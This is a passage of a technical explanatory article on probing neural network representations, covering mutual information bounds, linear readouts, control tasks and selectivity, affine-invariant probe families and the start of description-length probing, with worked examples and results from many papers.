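# Usable information relative to a network's later layers

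## Hidden layers, probes and the question of what a network encodes

Usable information relative to a network's later layers measures how much a hidden layer of a neural network encodes about a fact by how well the layers after it could extract that fact from its output. The idea comes from interpretability, the branch of machine learning that studies what goes on inside trained networks, and it responds to a problem with probes, one of the field's most common tools. A probe is a separate model that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's internal activations. Its accuracy depends on both the activations and the probe, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

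Probes also have practical uses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind runs in user-facing versions of its Gemini models to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. It may be enough for such a detector to work on new inputs, but a claim about what the network itself represents needs more evidence.

### Layers, representations and probes

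A neural network computes its output in stages, or layers. Each layer takes in a vector of numbers, applies a function whose weights training has fixed, and hands a new vector to the next layer:

$$x \to R_1 \to R_2 \to \dots \to R_L \to \text{output}.$$

An input's representation at layer $\ell$, written $R_\ell$, is the vector the network computes at that layer. The later layers are everything between $R_\ell$ and the output.

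In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every token (a word or a piece of one) has its own vector, and a layer adds to this vector instead of replacing it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update as

$$R_\ell = R_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(R_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(R'_\ell),$$

where $R'_\ell$ is the sum after the attention step. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network with a hidden layer of its own, and it works on each position separately.

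Suppose we want to know whether a layer encodes parts of speech. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music". The label, noun or verb, is the property $Y$. A researcher runs many labelled sentences through the network, records each word's vector at that layer, and trains a classifier to predict the label from the vector. The network's weights stay frozen, so training the classifier does not change the representations.

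Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that a probe's accuracy depends on the original model, the data that trained it, the probe itself and the probe's annotated dataset. Belinkov also found that researchers had taken a high score to show the quality of a representation, or the "readability" or "extractability" of the information in it, often without defining these terms. They had taken a low score to show that the property was absent, or that it was present in an unusable form. Those are quite different conclusions, and separating them requires some way to measure information.

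### Entropy, cross-entropy and mutual information

The entropy of a property is the average uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the representation. In bits,

$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y).$$

If "love" is a noun in half of its occurrences and a verb in the other half, its part of speech has an entropy of 1 bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

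Now suppose, artificially, that the representations of "love" fall into two equally common groups. In group A 90% of the occurrences are nouns, and in group B 90% are verbs. Anyone who sees the group still faces some uncertainty, the conditional entropy:

$$H(Y \mid R) = -0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.469 \text{ bits}.$$

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty,

$$I(Y;R) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid R) \approx 1 - 0.469 = 0.531 \text{ bits}.$$

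It is zero when the representation and the property are independent, and it reaches $H(Y)$ when the representation settles the property completely.

This calculation used the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. What a researcher has is a probe, which assigns its own probabilities $q(y \mid r)$ to the labels. The average penalty for those guesses is the cross-entropy,

$$H_q(Y \mid R) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(Y \mid R)\right].$$

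Take a probe that is a little too cautious and gives the likelier label a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.9. Its cross-entropy is $-0.9\log_2 0.8 - 0.1\log_2 0.2 \approx 0.522$ bits. Someone who subtracted this from 1 bit would estimate the mutual information at 0.478 bits, which is 0.053 too low. The error always runs in this direction. As Pimentel and colleagues show, the difference between cross-entropy and conditional entropy is an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the probe's probabilities lie from the true ones, and such a divergence is never negative. Hence

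$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R).$$

Any probe therefore gives a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from sampling error in the test data, and a better probe gives a tighter bound. Mutual information itself is defined without reference to a probe. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) describes it as the theoretical limit on how much anyone could extract from one variable about another. The definition in effect assumes an observer who knows the true distribution and can carry out any computation, however long.

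### The data processing inequality

That assumption has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to compare layers. For any function $c$,

$$I(Y; c(R)) \le I(Y;R).$$

By the data processing inequality, no function of a variable carries more mutual information about a property than the variable itself. Anyone who has $R$ can compute $c(R)$, so every prediction that $c(R)$ supports can also be made from $R$. In the "love" example, no function can raise the information above 0.531 bits. A function that swaps the names of groups A and B keeps all of it, and one that merges the groups loses all of it.

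Each layer of a network is a function of the layer before it, so mutual information with any property of the input can only fall or stay the same from one layer to the next. Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021) explain in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* that neuroscientists know this problem as "decoding from the retina". If a decoder can identify objects from activity late in the visual system, some decoder can also identify them from the retina, but this does not mean that the retina recognises objects.

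For a transformer, the inequality applies to all the token vectors at a layer taken together, but the vector at a single position can gain information with depth. For example, the input vector for "love", ignoring any position information, is the same in "love is blind" and "they love music". The vector at that position can indicate whether the word is a noun or a verb only after attention has added information from the neighbouring words.

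Equality holds whenever the function keeps distinct inputs distinct, and language models appear to do this. Pimentel and colleagues assumed it for BERT, an early transformer, because they considered two sentences extremely unlikely to produce exactly the same real-valued vector. They concluded that BERT's vectors contain as much information about parts of speech as the sentence itself. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025), Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved a similar result for decoder-only transformers, which generate text token by token. If the activation functions are smooth, the starting weights are drawn at random and training takes a finite number of gradient-descent steps, two different prompts produce different final vectors with probability one. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons across six language models. Their algorithm also reconstructs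 the exact prompt from the vectors at a layer by trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. Deliberately rounding the weights can break the guarantee, but ordinarily every layer of such a model has the same mutual information with any given property of the prompt, so mutual information can't show where in the network that property is encoded.

Image networks can lose information outright because the common ReLU activation replaces every negative number with zero, so many inputs can produce the same output. Even then, the measured loss depends on the decoder. In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) tried to reconstruct small patches of each layer's input from the layer's output in nine image classifiers. Among layers whose filters span more than one pixel, the share of variance a linear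 decoder could recover fell in seven of the networks from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last. Where a layer squeezed its input into fewer dimensions, nonlinear decoders recovered more the wider they were, so Spiridonov and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds.

### Linear readout

The most common restriction on a probe is to allow it only a linear readout, one affine map followed by a softmax:

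$$q(\cdot \mid r) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wr + b).$$

The probe has no hidden layer. It gives each label a score, which is a weighted sum of the vector's coordinates plus a constant, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two labels, the boundary between them is a flat surface through the space of representations.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, placed linear classifiers, called probes, at many layers of image classifiers. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature in many places without affecting it. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, the probe's error was 0.99 on the raw input, 0.94 after the first block of layers and 0.31 after the last, with an almost unbroken decline in between. By the data processing inequality, the layers cannot have added information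 about the category, so the error fell because they put the existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use more easily. To illustrate that "computational convenience matters", and not just entropy, Alain and Bengio show a photograph of a lion beside a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person facing a lion could only use the photograph in time to react.

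A linear readout can fail to recover a property that the vector fully determines. If a representation has two coordinates, $r_1$ and $r_2$, each independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and the property is whether their signs agree, then the mutual information between the vector and the property is 1 bit. But $(+1,+1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ share a label, and any weighted sum of the coordinates takes opposite values at these two points. The same is true of the two points where the signs differ. The best linear readout therefore assigns a probability of one half everywhere, which gives a cross-entropy of 1 bit and an information estimate of zero. If a layer of two ReLU units then computes $\max(0, r_1+r_2)$ and $\max(0, -r_1-r_2)$, their sum is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so a linear readout of that layer can recover the property perfectly.

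Trained networks contain structure of this sort. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Nanda and colleagues of a small language model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a stone was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, but probes for whether it was "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, reached 99%. A stone's colour follows from its ownership together with whose turn it is, as in the puzzle of the two signs. Networks can also code by magnitude. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. The networks stored each token at a scale that depended on its position, so no linear subspace isolated it,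 yet they repeated at least 95% of the sequences correctly.

Training a linear readout is a convex problem, so the search cannot get stuck in a false optimum, and given enough data, a poor result reflects the representations themselves. Larger probes lack this guarantee. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a probe for a language model's eventual answer may fail to train because of the optimisation, so the failure is not evidence that the hidden states lack the information.

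### Encoded, or computed by the probe?

A probe's success is no easier to interpret. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked whether a probe's high accuracy shows that the representation encodes linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. They observe that if a representation preserves its input without loss, a sufficiently flexible probe can learn any task from it, given enough labelled examples. Such a probe could recover the sentence and then do all the grammatical analysis itself. In the example of the two signs, one might say that the representation encodes agreement nonlinearly, or that it encodes two signs and the probe's ReLU units compare them, and the probe's results are the same under either description.

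Sometimes the choice of probe hardly matters. On the first layer of ELMo, an older language model, Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy, and their probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3%. The difference was much larger in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, where Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026) probed a Qwen3.6 language model as it reasoned through a grid maze, to predict which of four moves it would choose if forced to answer at that point. At the layer where the move was most decodable, a linear probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.507 and an MLP probe 0.626, where chance is 0.25. They report both figures because, they note, the field has no consensus on how complex a probe should be.

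Answers to Hewitt and Liang's question differ in whether the decoder applied to the representation is unlimited, simple, penalized for its complexity, or limited to what the later layers could compute. V-information, a version of mutual information restricted to a chosen set of prediction functions, makes the choice of decoder explicit. It measures how much information those functions could extract, which may be more than the network uses.

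## The strongest probe or the simplest: two opposite rules

Researchers still disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Hewitt and Liang argued in 2019 that a good probe should do poorly at learning arbitrary labels, and by this standard linear probes usually did best in their experiments. Pimentel and colleagues replied a year later that researchers should use whichever probe predicts the property best, however complex it is. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) cites both positions and treats the choice as ordinary model selection, to be decided by which probe generalizes best. This is sensible for a detector, but it leaves open what a probe's success implies about the network.

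### Probing as an estimate of mutual information

Pimentel and colleagues start from the informal question of how much a representation encodes about a property. They take mutual information, $I(Y;R)$, as its natural formal version, which makes a probe merely a way to estimate that number. To see how good the estimate is, write the conditional entropy with the true probabilities $p$, then multiply and divide by the probe's probabilities $q$ inside the logarithm:

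$$\begin{aligned}
H(Y\mid R) &= -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 p(Y\mid R)\right]\\
&= -\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 q(Y\mid R)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\frac{p(Y\mid R)}{q(Y\mid R)}\right]\\
&= H_q(Y\mid R)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).
\end{aligned}$$

The last term is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. Subtracting both sides from $H(Y)$ gives

$$I(Y;R)=H(Y)-H_q(Y\mid R)+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q).$$

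Dropping the divergence term gives the lower bound from the previous section. In the "love" example, this term was the cautious probe's shortfall of 0.053 bits.

Neither $I(Y;R)$ nor $H(Y)$ depends on the probe. If a larger probe lowers the cross-entropy by 0.1 bits, its divergence must also be 0.1 bits smaller, and the estimate moves 0.1 bits closer to $I(Y;R)$. A probe that has only memorized its training examples will have a higher cross-entropy on new ones, which lowers the estimate, so overfitting is no reason to prefer the smaller probe. A probe that is too simple can miss information altogether. In the puzzle of the two signs, the linear readout gave an estimate of zero when the true value was 1 bit.

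On this view, a probe that predicts $Y$ well from $R$ has learned how the two are related, and mutual information measures the strength of that relationship. Asking whether the representation encodes the structure or the probe has learned the task therefore sets up a false dichotomy.

### What BERT adds to the word

An estimate in bits is hard to interpret without a baseline. Most words have one usual part of speech, so a decoder that recovered only the word, and nothing about its sentence, would already do well. Pimentel and colleagues therefore compare $R$ with $c(R)$, where the control function $c$ removes the context. It identifies the word type, meaning the word regardless of where it occurs, and returns a fixed vector for it. They define the gain as

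$$G=I(Y;R)-I(Y;c(R))=H(Y\mid c(R))-H(Y\mid R).$$

Because $R$ determines $c(R)$, the gain equals the conditional mutual information $I(Y;R\mid c(R))$, which is the information the representation adds about $Y$ when the word is already known. The gain cannot be negative, by the data processing inequality.

They estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in eleven languages, including Basque, Korean, Tamil and English. Their main control was fastText, which assigns each word a single vector learned from text. Following their rule, they trained fifty MLPs of varying size for each estimate and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data.

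In English, parts of speech had an entropy of 3.61 bits. The fastText vector left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and the BERT vector left 0.23, so BERT's gain was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the entropy. The gain was positive in only five languages. It was highest in Korean, at 8.8%, and was −4.2% in Turkish. The second task was predicting dependency labels, which name a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. These labels depend more on context, and BERT's gain was positive in every language, but it ranged only from 1.2% in Turkish to 12.2% in English. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that part-of-speech tagging is a poor test of what a contextual representation contains, because the word alone nearly determines the tag.

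The negative gains also reveal a weakness in the method. A true gain can't be negative, but the estimate is a difference between two cross-entropies, so its error is the difference between the two probes' divergences from the true probabilities. Each probe gives a valid lower bound on its own mutual information, but the difference between two lower bounds doesn't bound the true gain. In Turkish, the estimate was negative even with the best of fifty probes, so the best BERT probe must have been further from the true probabilities than the best fastText probe.

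### Is the information the same in every layer?

The result that BERT's vectors contain as much information as the sentence itself, which Pimentel and colleagues called "cynical", has a short proof. If BERT never gives two sentences the same vectors, it has an inverse, and the data processing inequality applies in both directions:

$$I(Y;X)\ge I(Y;\mathrm{BERT}(X))\ge I(Y;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(X)))=I(Y;X),$$

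where $X$ is the sentence. The first and last terms are the same, so all of them are equal. With perfect probes, the gain would be the information that a sentence provides about a word's grammatical role beyond the word itself. This is a fact about the language, and it would come out the same for any other network that loses nothing.

The premise rested on the argument that there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors that could represent them. This argument is not enough, because it applies equally to a network that maps every sentence to zero. The premise also needs a reason to rule out such networks, which Nikolaou and colleagues supplied for decoder-only transformers.

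Nikolaou and colleagues fix two different prompts and treat the squared distance between the prompts' final vectors as a function of the network's weights. When the network's components are smooth enough, this function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. A single setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different final vectors rules out the first case, and they construct one by making an attention head attend to the first token where the prompts differ. Randomly drawn weights therefore lie outside the volume-zero set with probability one. Gradient descent does not move them into it either, because its steps cannot map a region of positive volume into a set of volume zero. Since a model with a fixed context length has finitely many prompts, the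 result holds for all pairs at once.

This strengthens the premise for today's text generators, though not quite in the form that Pimentel and colleagues used. The theorem does not cover BERT, which is not a decoder because its attention runs in both directions. They also assumed that every individual word vector is unique to its sentence, which is false in a decoder. A decoder's vector at a given position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so "love" has the same vector at the start of "love is blind" as at the start of "love them". The whole sequence of vectors is still unique, because the last vector already identifies the prompt.

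There are also practical limits. In a sample of 100,000 prompts, the closest pair of final-token vectors in Llama-3.1-8B was only 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.620 apart at the last. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extended the proof to each layer separately and then tested the effect of rounding the activations. Rounding to 8 bits produced no collisions in the prompts tested, but rounding to 4 bits produced a small number, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for reconstructing prompts needs the vectors at every position. They leave efficient recovery from the last vector alone to future work, even though that vector contains the whole prompt in principle.

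The better the premise holds, though, the less the strongest-probe rule can tell us about a network. If two layers have the same mutual information with a property, then

$$H_{q_1}(Y\mid R_1)-H_{q_2}(Y\mid R_2)=\mathrm{KL}_1-\mathrm{KL}_2.$$

Any difference between the probes' cross-entropies at the two layers comes from how far each probe falls short of a perfect one. Alain and Bengio plotted probe performance against depth. Pimentel and colleagues would regard the variation in such a plot as entirely estimation error, since perfect probes would produce a flat line.

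Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, used the same equation to defend Hewitt and Liang's question. They observed that a low cross-entropy can come from high mutual information, which they identify with a rich representation, or from a low divergence, which they identify with a probe that has learned the task. The algebra is right, but the second identification is imprecise. A low divergence means that the probe has matched the true relationship between $R$ and $Y$, but this may have been easy because the network had already put the information in a convenient form, so the divergence depends on the network as well as the probe.

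A researcher also cannot always get near the true value by training a stronger probe. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) considers labels that depend on the input through a pseudorandom function, a deterministic rule whose outputs no efficient procedure can tell from random ones. An MLP can represent such a rule but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, cannot learn it from any feasible number of examples. Any probe a researcher could train would therefore do no better than chance on new inputs, even though the input completely determines the label.

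Pimentel and Cotterell later revised the approach in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. Given unlimited data and computation, they wrote, there would be no point in using pre-trained representations at all. Their replacement measures what an agent can extract after seeing $N$ labelled examples:

$$I_N(R\to Y)=H_N(Y)-H_N(Y\mid R).$$

Here both terms are cross-entropies under the agent's beliefs at that stage. The data processing inequality no longer applies, so a layer can make information more available, and a representation can even make the agent's predictions worse. With very little data, the agent predicted worse using BERT's vectors than it would have using only the frequencies of the labels. As $N$ grows, the measure approaches mutual information if the agent's models include the true distribution, and V-information if they do not. The measure can again distinguish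 between layers, but its value depends on the agent's models, its prior and the amount of data. In the original paper, Pimentel and colleagues had already written that simple probes may show whether information is in a form that later users of the representation can easily exploit, and had urged the field to define "ease of extraction" rigorously.

### Why simple has usually meant linear

Alain and Bengio chose linear probes because the last layer of an image classifier is itself a linear map followed by a softmax, so the network's task is to produce a representation that a linear classifier can use. A linear probe at an earlier layer measures how close the network has come to such a representation by that point. Training pushes only the last layer to be linearly separable, and Alain and Bengio describe separability in the middle of the network as a by-product.

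This is a good argument at the last layer, where the probe has the same form as the component that reads the representation. At earlier layers, the next component contains attention or an MLP, and the argument doesn't show that information must be linear for that component to use it. Theoretical work on language models has the same gap. Lee and colleagues point out that the main proofs of linear structure assume a model whose output is a softmax of products between the representation and a vector for each possible next token. Only the final representation fits that description, so the proofs don't apply to earlier layers.

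The evidence from intermediate layers is mixed. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists many properties that researchers have found along linear directions, including sentiment, latitude and longitude, and political perspective. It also lists days of the week on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers on a spiral in several models. These shapes contradict the idea that each feature has its own direction, but a linear probe can sometimes still distinguish the values. For example, each of seven points spaced around a circle lies furthest out in some direction, so a linear probe can tell the days apart.

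A linear probe isn't necessarily small, either. The first layers of Inception v3, one of the image classifiers that Alain and Bengio studied, have a few million features each, and a single linear probe on one of them would have taken up several gigabytes, more than the network itself. They had to reduce the number of features, partly because a probe that large could overfit. A linear probe can also succeed on a network that has learned nothing. In a small, untrained network for recognizing handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, mostly at the first ReLU, because random nonlinear features made the digits easier to separate.

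### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang proposed measuring how much a probe of any form can learn by itself. They compared probes to "craftspeople" rather than thermometers, because craftspeople's results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

To test that skill, they built control tasks. For part-of-speech tagging, they took the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus of annotated English, and drew one at random for each word type. They drew the tags in roughly the proportions in which they occur in the corpus, so that the control task had a similar mix of labels. If "love" happened to draw the tag for adverbs, it kept this tag in every sentence, whatever its actual role. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by identifying the word and remembering the tag assigned to it. No probe can do better than chance on words that were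 missing from its training data. Selectivity is then

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

The second task was to predict dependency edges, or which other word in the sentence each word depends on. The control version again made a random choice for each word type, which then always attached to itself, to the first word or to the last word. In place of the linear probe, this task used a bilinear probe, which scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors together through a matrix of learned weights.

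Hewitt and Liang obtained these results, in percent, on the first layer of ELMo, with 1,000 hidden units in each MLP layer and no regularization:

| Task | Probe | Accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Part of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech | MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
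| Dependency edges | Bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The MLPs are 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on parts of speech and more than 20 points more accurate on the control task, so the small gain on parts of speech may come from the probe's own capacity. But the linear probe also learned most of the control task's random labels, so making a probe linear does little to stop it from memorizing. Cutting the one-layer MLP's hidden layer to ten units raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

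The choice is harder for dependency edges, where the MLPs are several points more accurate. Hewitt and Liang accept that a bilinear function may be unable to extract some syntactic information, and that a researcher might prefer an MLP for this reason. They meant selectivity to put accuracy in context, and it doesn't determine how much accuracy a researcher should give up for more selectivity.

Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%, which had suggested that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggested instead that the first layer makes it easier to recognize the word, which the probe then uses to guess the part of speech. Their results for an untrained network on top of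 ELMo's basic word vectors support this explanation. A linear probe on that network reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as on the second layer, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

Researchers still use control tasks, with labels adapted to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict success or failure from hidden states along a language model's written reasoning. Such a probe could do well just by detecting how far along the reasoning is, since success is more common at some positions than at others. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any other relation between states and labels. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes at the main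 layers beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 0.263 in a Qwen model with 7 billion. Position therefore can't be the whole explanation for the probes' performance, and this conclusion doesn't depend on whether selectivity is a good way to choose between probes.

### Whose ability does a control task measure?

Pimentel and colleagues objected that the ideal solver of a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. It returns the tag seen in training for each known word and the most common tag for every other word. Rewarding selectivity therefore means rewarding probes that are bad at memorizing, although knowing a language involves much memorization, starting with its words.

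The two sides also interpret the same errors differently. Hewitt and Liang noticed that their MLP often mislabelled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural proper nouns. They suspected that the MLP was combining separate signs that a word was plural and that it was a name in a way that the network did not. For Pimentel and colleagues, such an error only shows that the probe should have been better. Counting errors can't settle their disagreement, which is about whether the probe should imitate the network or extract as much as possible from it.

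A more damaging objection came from Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*. Instead of attaching a classifier, they had GPT-2 itself answer the probing question. They gave it the sentence followed by the word to classify, and read off which of several special label tokens it considered most likely to come next. GPT-2's weights stayed frozen, but they trained a prefix of 200 artificial token vectors to steer it towards the task. They then compared this method with two ordinary probes, on the trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights. The accuracies below are in percent:

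| Method | Part of speech, trained | Control, trained | Selectivity, trained | Part of speech, random | Control, random |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

Accuracy on the control task evidently depends on how easily a word's identity can be read from the representation, not only on what the probe can learn by itself. When the network was random, the MLP's control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% and the linear probe's from 48.8% to 35.8%. If only the probe mattered, changing the network should not have affected either accuracy.

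The two checks also rank prompting differently. Its selectivity on the trained network is the lowest of the three methods, which would make it the worst. On the random network, its accuracy is barely above the 12.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag, which would make it the best, because it seems to learn the least by itself. The methods are not perfectly comparable, because the linear probe used only GPT-2's last layer, the MLP used a learned mixture of layers, and prompting has its own parameters in the trained prefix. But control accuracy falls within each method, so these differences can't explain the fall.

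Hewitt and Liang themselves used this dependence to explain why ELMo's second layer was more selective. Researchers can use selectivity to compare probes on a single representation. When they compare representations, however, a higher score may mean that the property is easier to read or that the word is harder to read, and the score does not distinguish between the two.

Zhu and Rudzicz argued that control tasks and control functions select nearly the same probes. Their proof assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, but in Hewitt and Liang's construction the word type fixes the control label, so any representation that identifies the word also determines the label. Their experiments also do not show close agreement. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two criteria was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. Zhu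 and Rudzicz considered these correlations high because they were about the same as the correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion, but those were also below 0.2.

Barez and colleagues do not rely on any one of these checks in their practical advice. They recommend using simple probes where possible, comparing against random representations, and being cautious when an MLP succeeds where a linear probe fails. They also suggest description-length probing, which penalizes a probe for its complexity.

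### Probe families and changes of coordinates

None of this explains why a simple probe should be a linear one. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tried to derive the answer from a principle about coordinates. Imagine two language models that give identical output scores for every input. Their final representations are $h(x)$ and $h'(x)$, and the matrices $U$ and $U'$ turn these into scores, so that

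$$U'h'(x)=Uh(x)\quad\text{for every input }x.$$

Suppose both matrices have full column rank and the vectors $h(x)$ span their space. Then $h'(x)=Ah(x)$ for a single invertible matrix $A$. If the final layer also has bias terms, there can be a constant shift as well, so $h'(x)=Ah(x)+b$. The models' behaviour therefore fixes their final representations only up to an invertible affine change of coordinates. Lee and Kondor conclude that a probe's success should not depend on which of these coordinate systems a model uses. If a probe family contains the scoring function $f(r)$, it should also contain $f(Ar+b)$ for every invertible $A$ and every $b$.

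That alone would permit the family of all continuous functions, so they also require a probe family to be shallow, meaning that it is a finite-dimensional linear space: all the weighted sums of some fixed, finite list of functions. They prove that, apart from the family containing only zero, the families that meet both conditions are exactly the polynomials up to some fixed degree. Degree one gives linear probes, and degree two adds the squares and products of coordinates.

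Polynomials pass because shifting them doesn't change their degree. For example, shifting $r_1^2$ by $t$ gives $r_1^2+2tr_1+t^2$. A ReLU does not pass because shifting $\max(0,r_1)$ moves its corner, and no finite list of functions can produce a corner at every possible position.

Full polynomials soon become unwieldy. For example, a quadratic probe on a vector with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million coefficients per label. Lee and Kondor therefore favour low-rank probes, which add up a few products of linear scores, such as $(v_1\cdot r)(v_2\cdot r)$. A linear change of coordinates turns each linear score into another linear score, so the number of products does not grow. The probe also needs the lower-degree terms to allow for shifts. A probe limited to a few chosen products of individual coordinates fails, because a change of coordinates spreads each product over many others. In one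 test on artificial data, Lee and Kondor converted a fitted full quadratic probe to 20 new coordinate systems, and it reproduced its scores almost exactly. A probe restricted to its 50 original products did far worse than predicting the average every time.

The two conditions sort the common families as follows:

| Probe family | Stable under affine changes | Finite-dimensional linear space |
|---|---|---|
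| Linear | Yes | Yes |
| All polynomials up to a fixed degree | Yes | Yes |
| Low-rank polynomials with all lower-degree terms | Yes | Generally no |
| Polynomials in a fixed few products of coordinates | No | Yes |
| MLPs of fixed width, with biases | Yes | No |

An MLP's first layer can absorb any affine change of coordinates into its weights and biases, so requiring stability under such changes does not exclude MLPs. Only the second condition excludes them, because the sum of two MLPs generally needs a wider MLP. But Lee and Kondor allow low-rank polynomials, which generally fail that condition too, because the sum of two low-rank probes can have a higher rank. Their ban on MLPs therefore comes from how they define "shallow". Stability under changes of coordinates is also a property of the whole probe family, not of how researchers train the probes. For example, weight decay, which penalizes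 large weights, can favour a different linear probe after the coordinates are stretched.

The symmetry does not determine the probe's polynomial degree either. When Lee and Kondor embedded the two-sign puzzle in 64 dimensions, linear probes stayed at chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.501, while quadratic probes reached 1.000. Both families are stable, so the principle does not settle whether the representation encodes agreement or only the two signs.

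In one experiment on real text, for example, Lee and Kondor used Pythia language models to test whether a subject and a verb agree in number, as in "dogs bark". They trained 30 linear probes for properties of single words, applied them to both words and combined the 60 scores. On the largest model, a linear combination reached an AUROC of 0.755, a full quadratic 0.872 and a single product of linear scores 0.955. The full quadratic did worse than the single product because it overfitted. However, Lee and Kondor had paired each subject with a verb from a different sentence, to keep the probes from exploiting clues about which sentence a word came from. The network had never processed the two words together, so it cannot have represented whether they agreed. It represented each word's number, and the probe computed the agreement. Hewitt and Liang had worried that probes would compute properties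 themselves in this way, and here a probe that passes the symmetry test did so.

Lee and Kondor also caution that the symmetry is exact only at the final readout, and that middle layers may have weaker or richer symmetries that would allow other families of probes. Their argument, like Alain and Bengio's, is therefore strongest at the final readout, where the network's next step is a linear map. In the middle of a network, as Ivanova and colleagues observe, the step from one layer to the next is usually nonlinear, so a linear probe does not accurately model what the network does with the representation.

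## Charging the probe for its complexity

A third approach allows any probe but takes its complexity into account. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed judging a representation by how much it helps compress the labels, counting the probe as part of the compressed file. They drew on the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. Grünwald and Roos write in *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) that the best explanation of a set of data is the one that gives the shortest description of it.

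### Sending labels to Bob

Alice has $n$ representations with their labels. Bob has the same representations without the labels, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If they already share a probe $q$, a standard code can send all the labels in

$$L_q=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log_2 q(y_i\mid r_i)$$

bits, give or take one bit for the whole message. A label that the probe gives a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and one that it gives 0.9 costs 0.15 bits. The total is $n$ times the probe's cross-entropy on those labels, so better prediction means a shorter message. Without a probe, Alice could still send each of $K$ possible labels at a flat rate of $\log_2 K$ bits.

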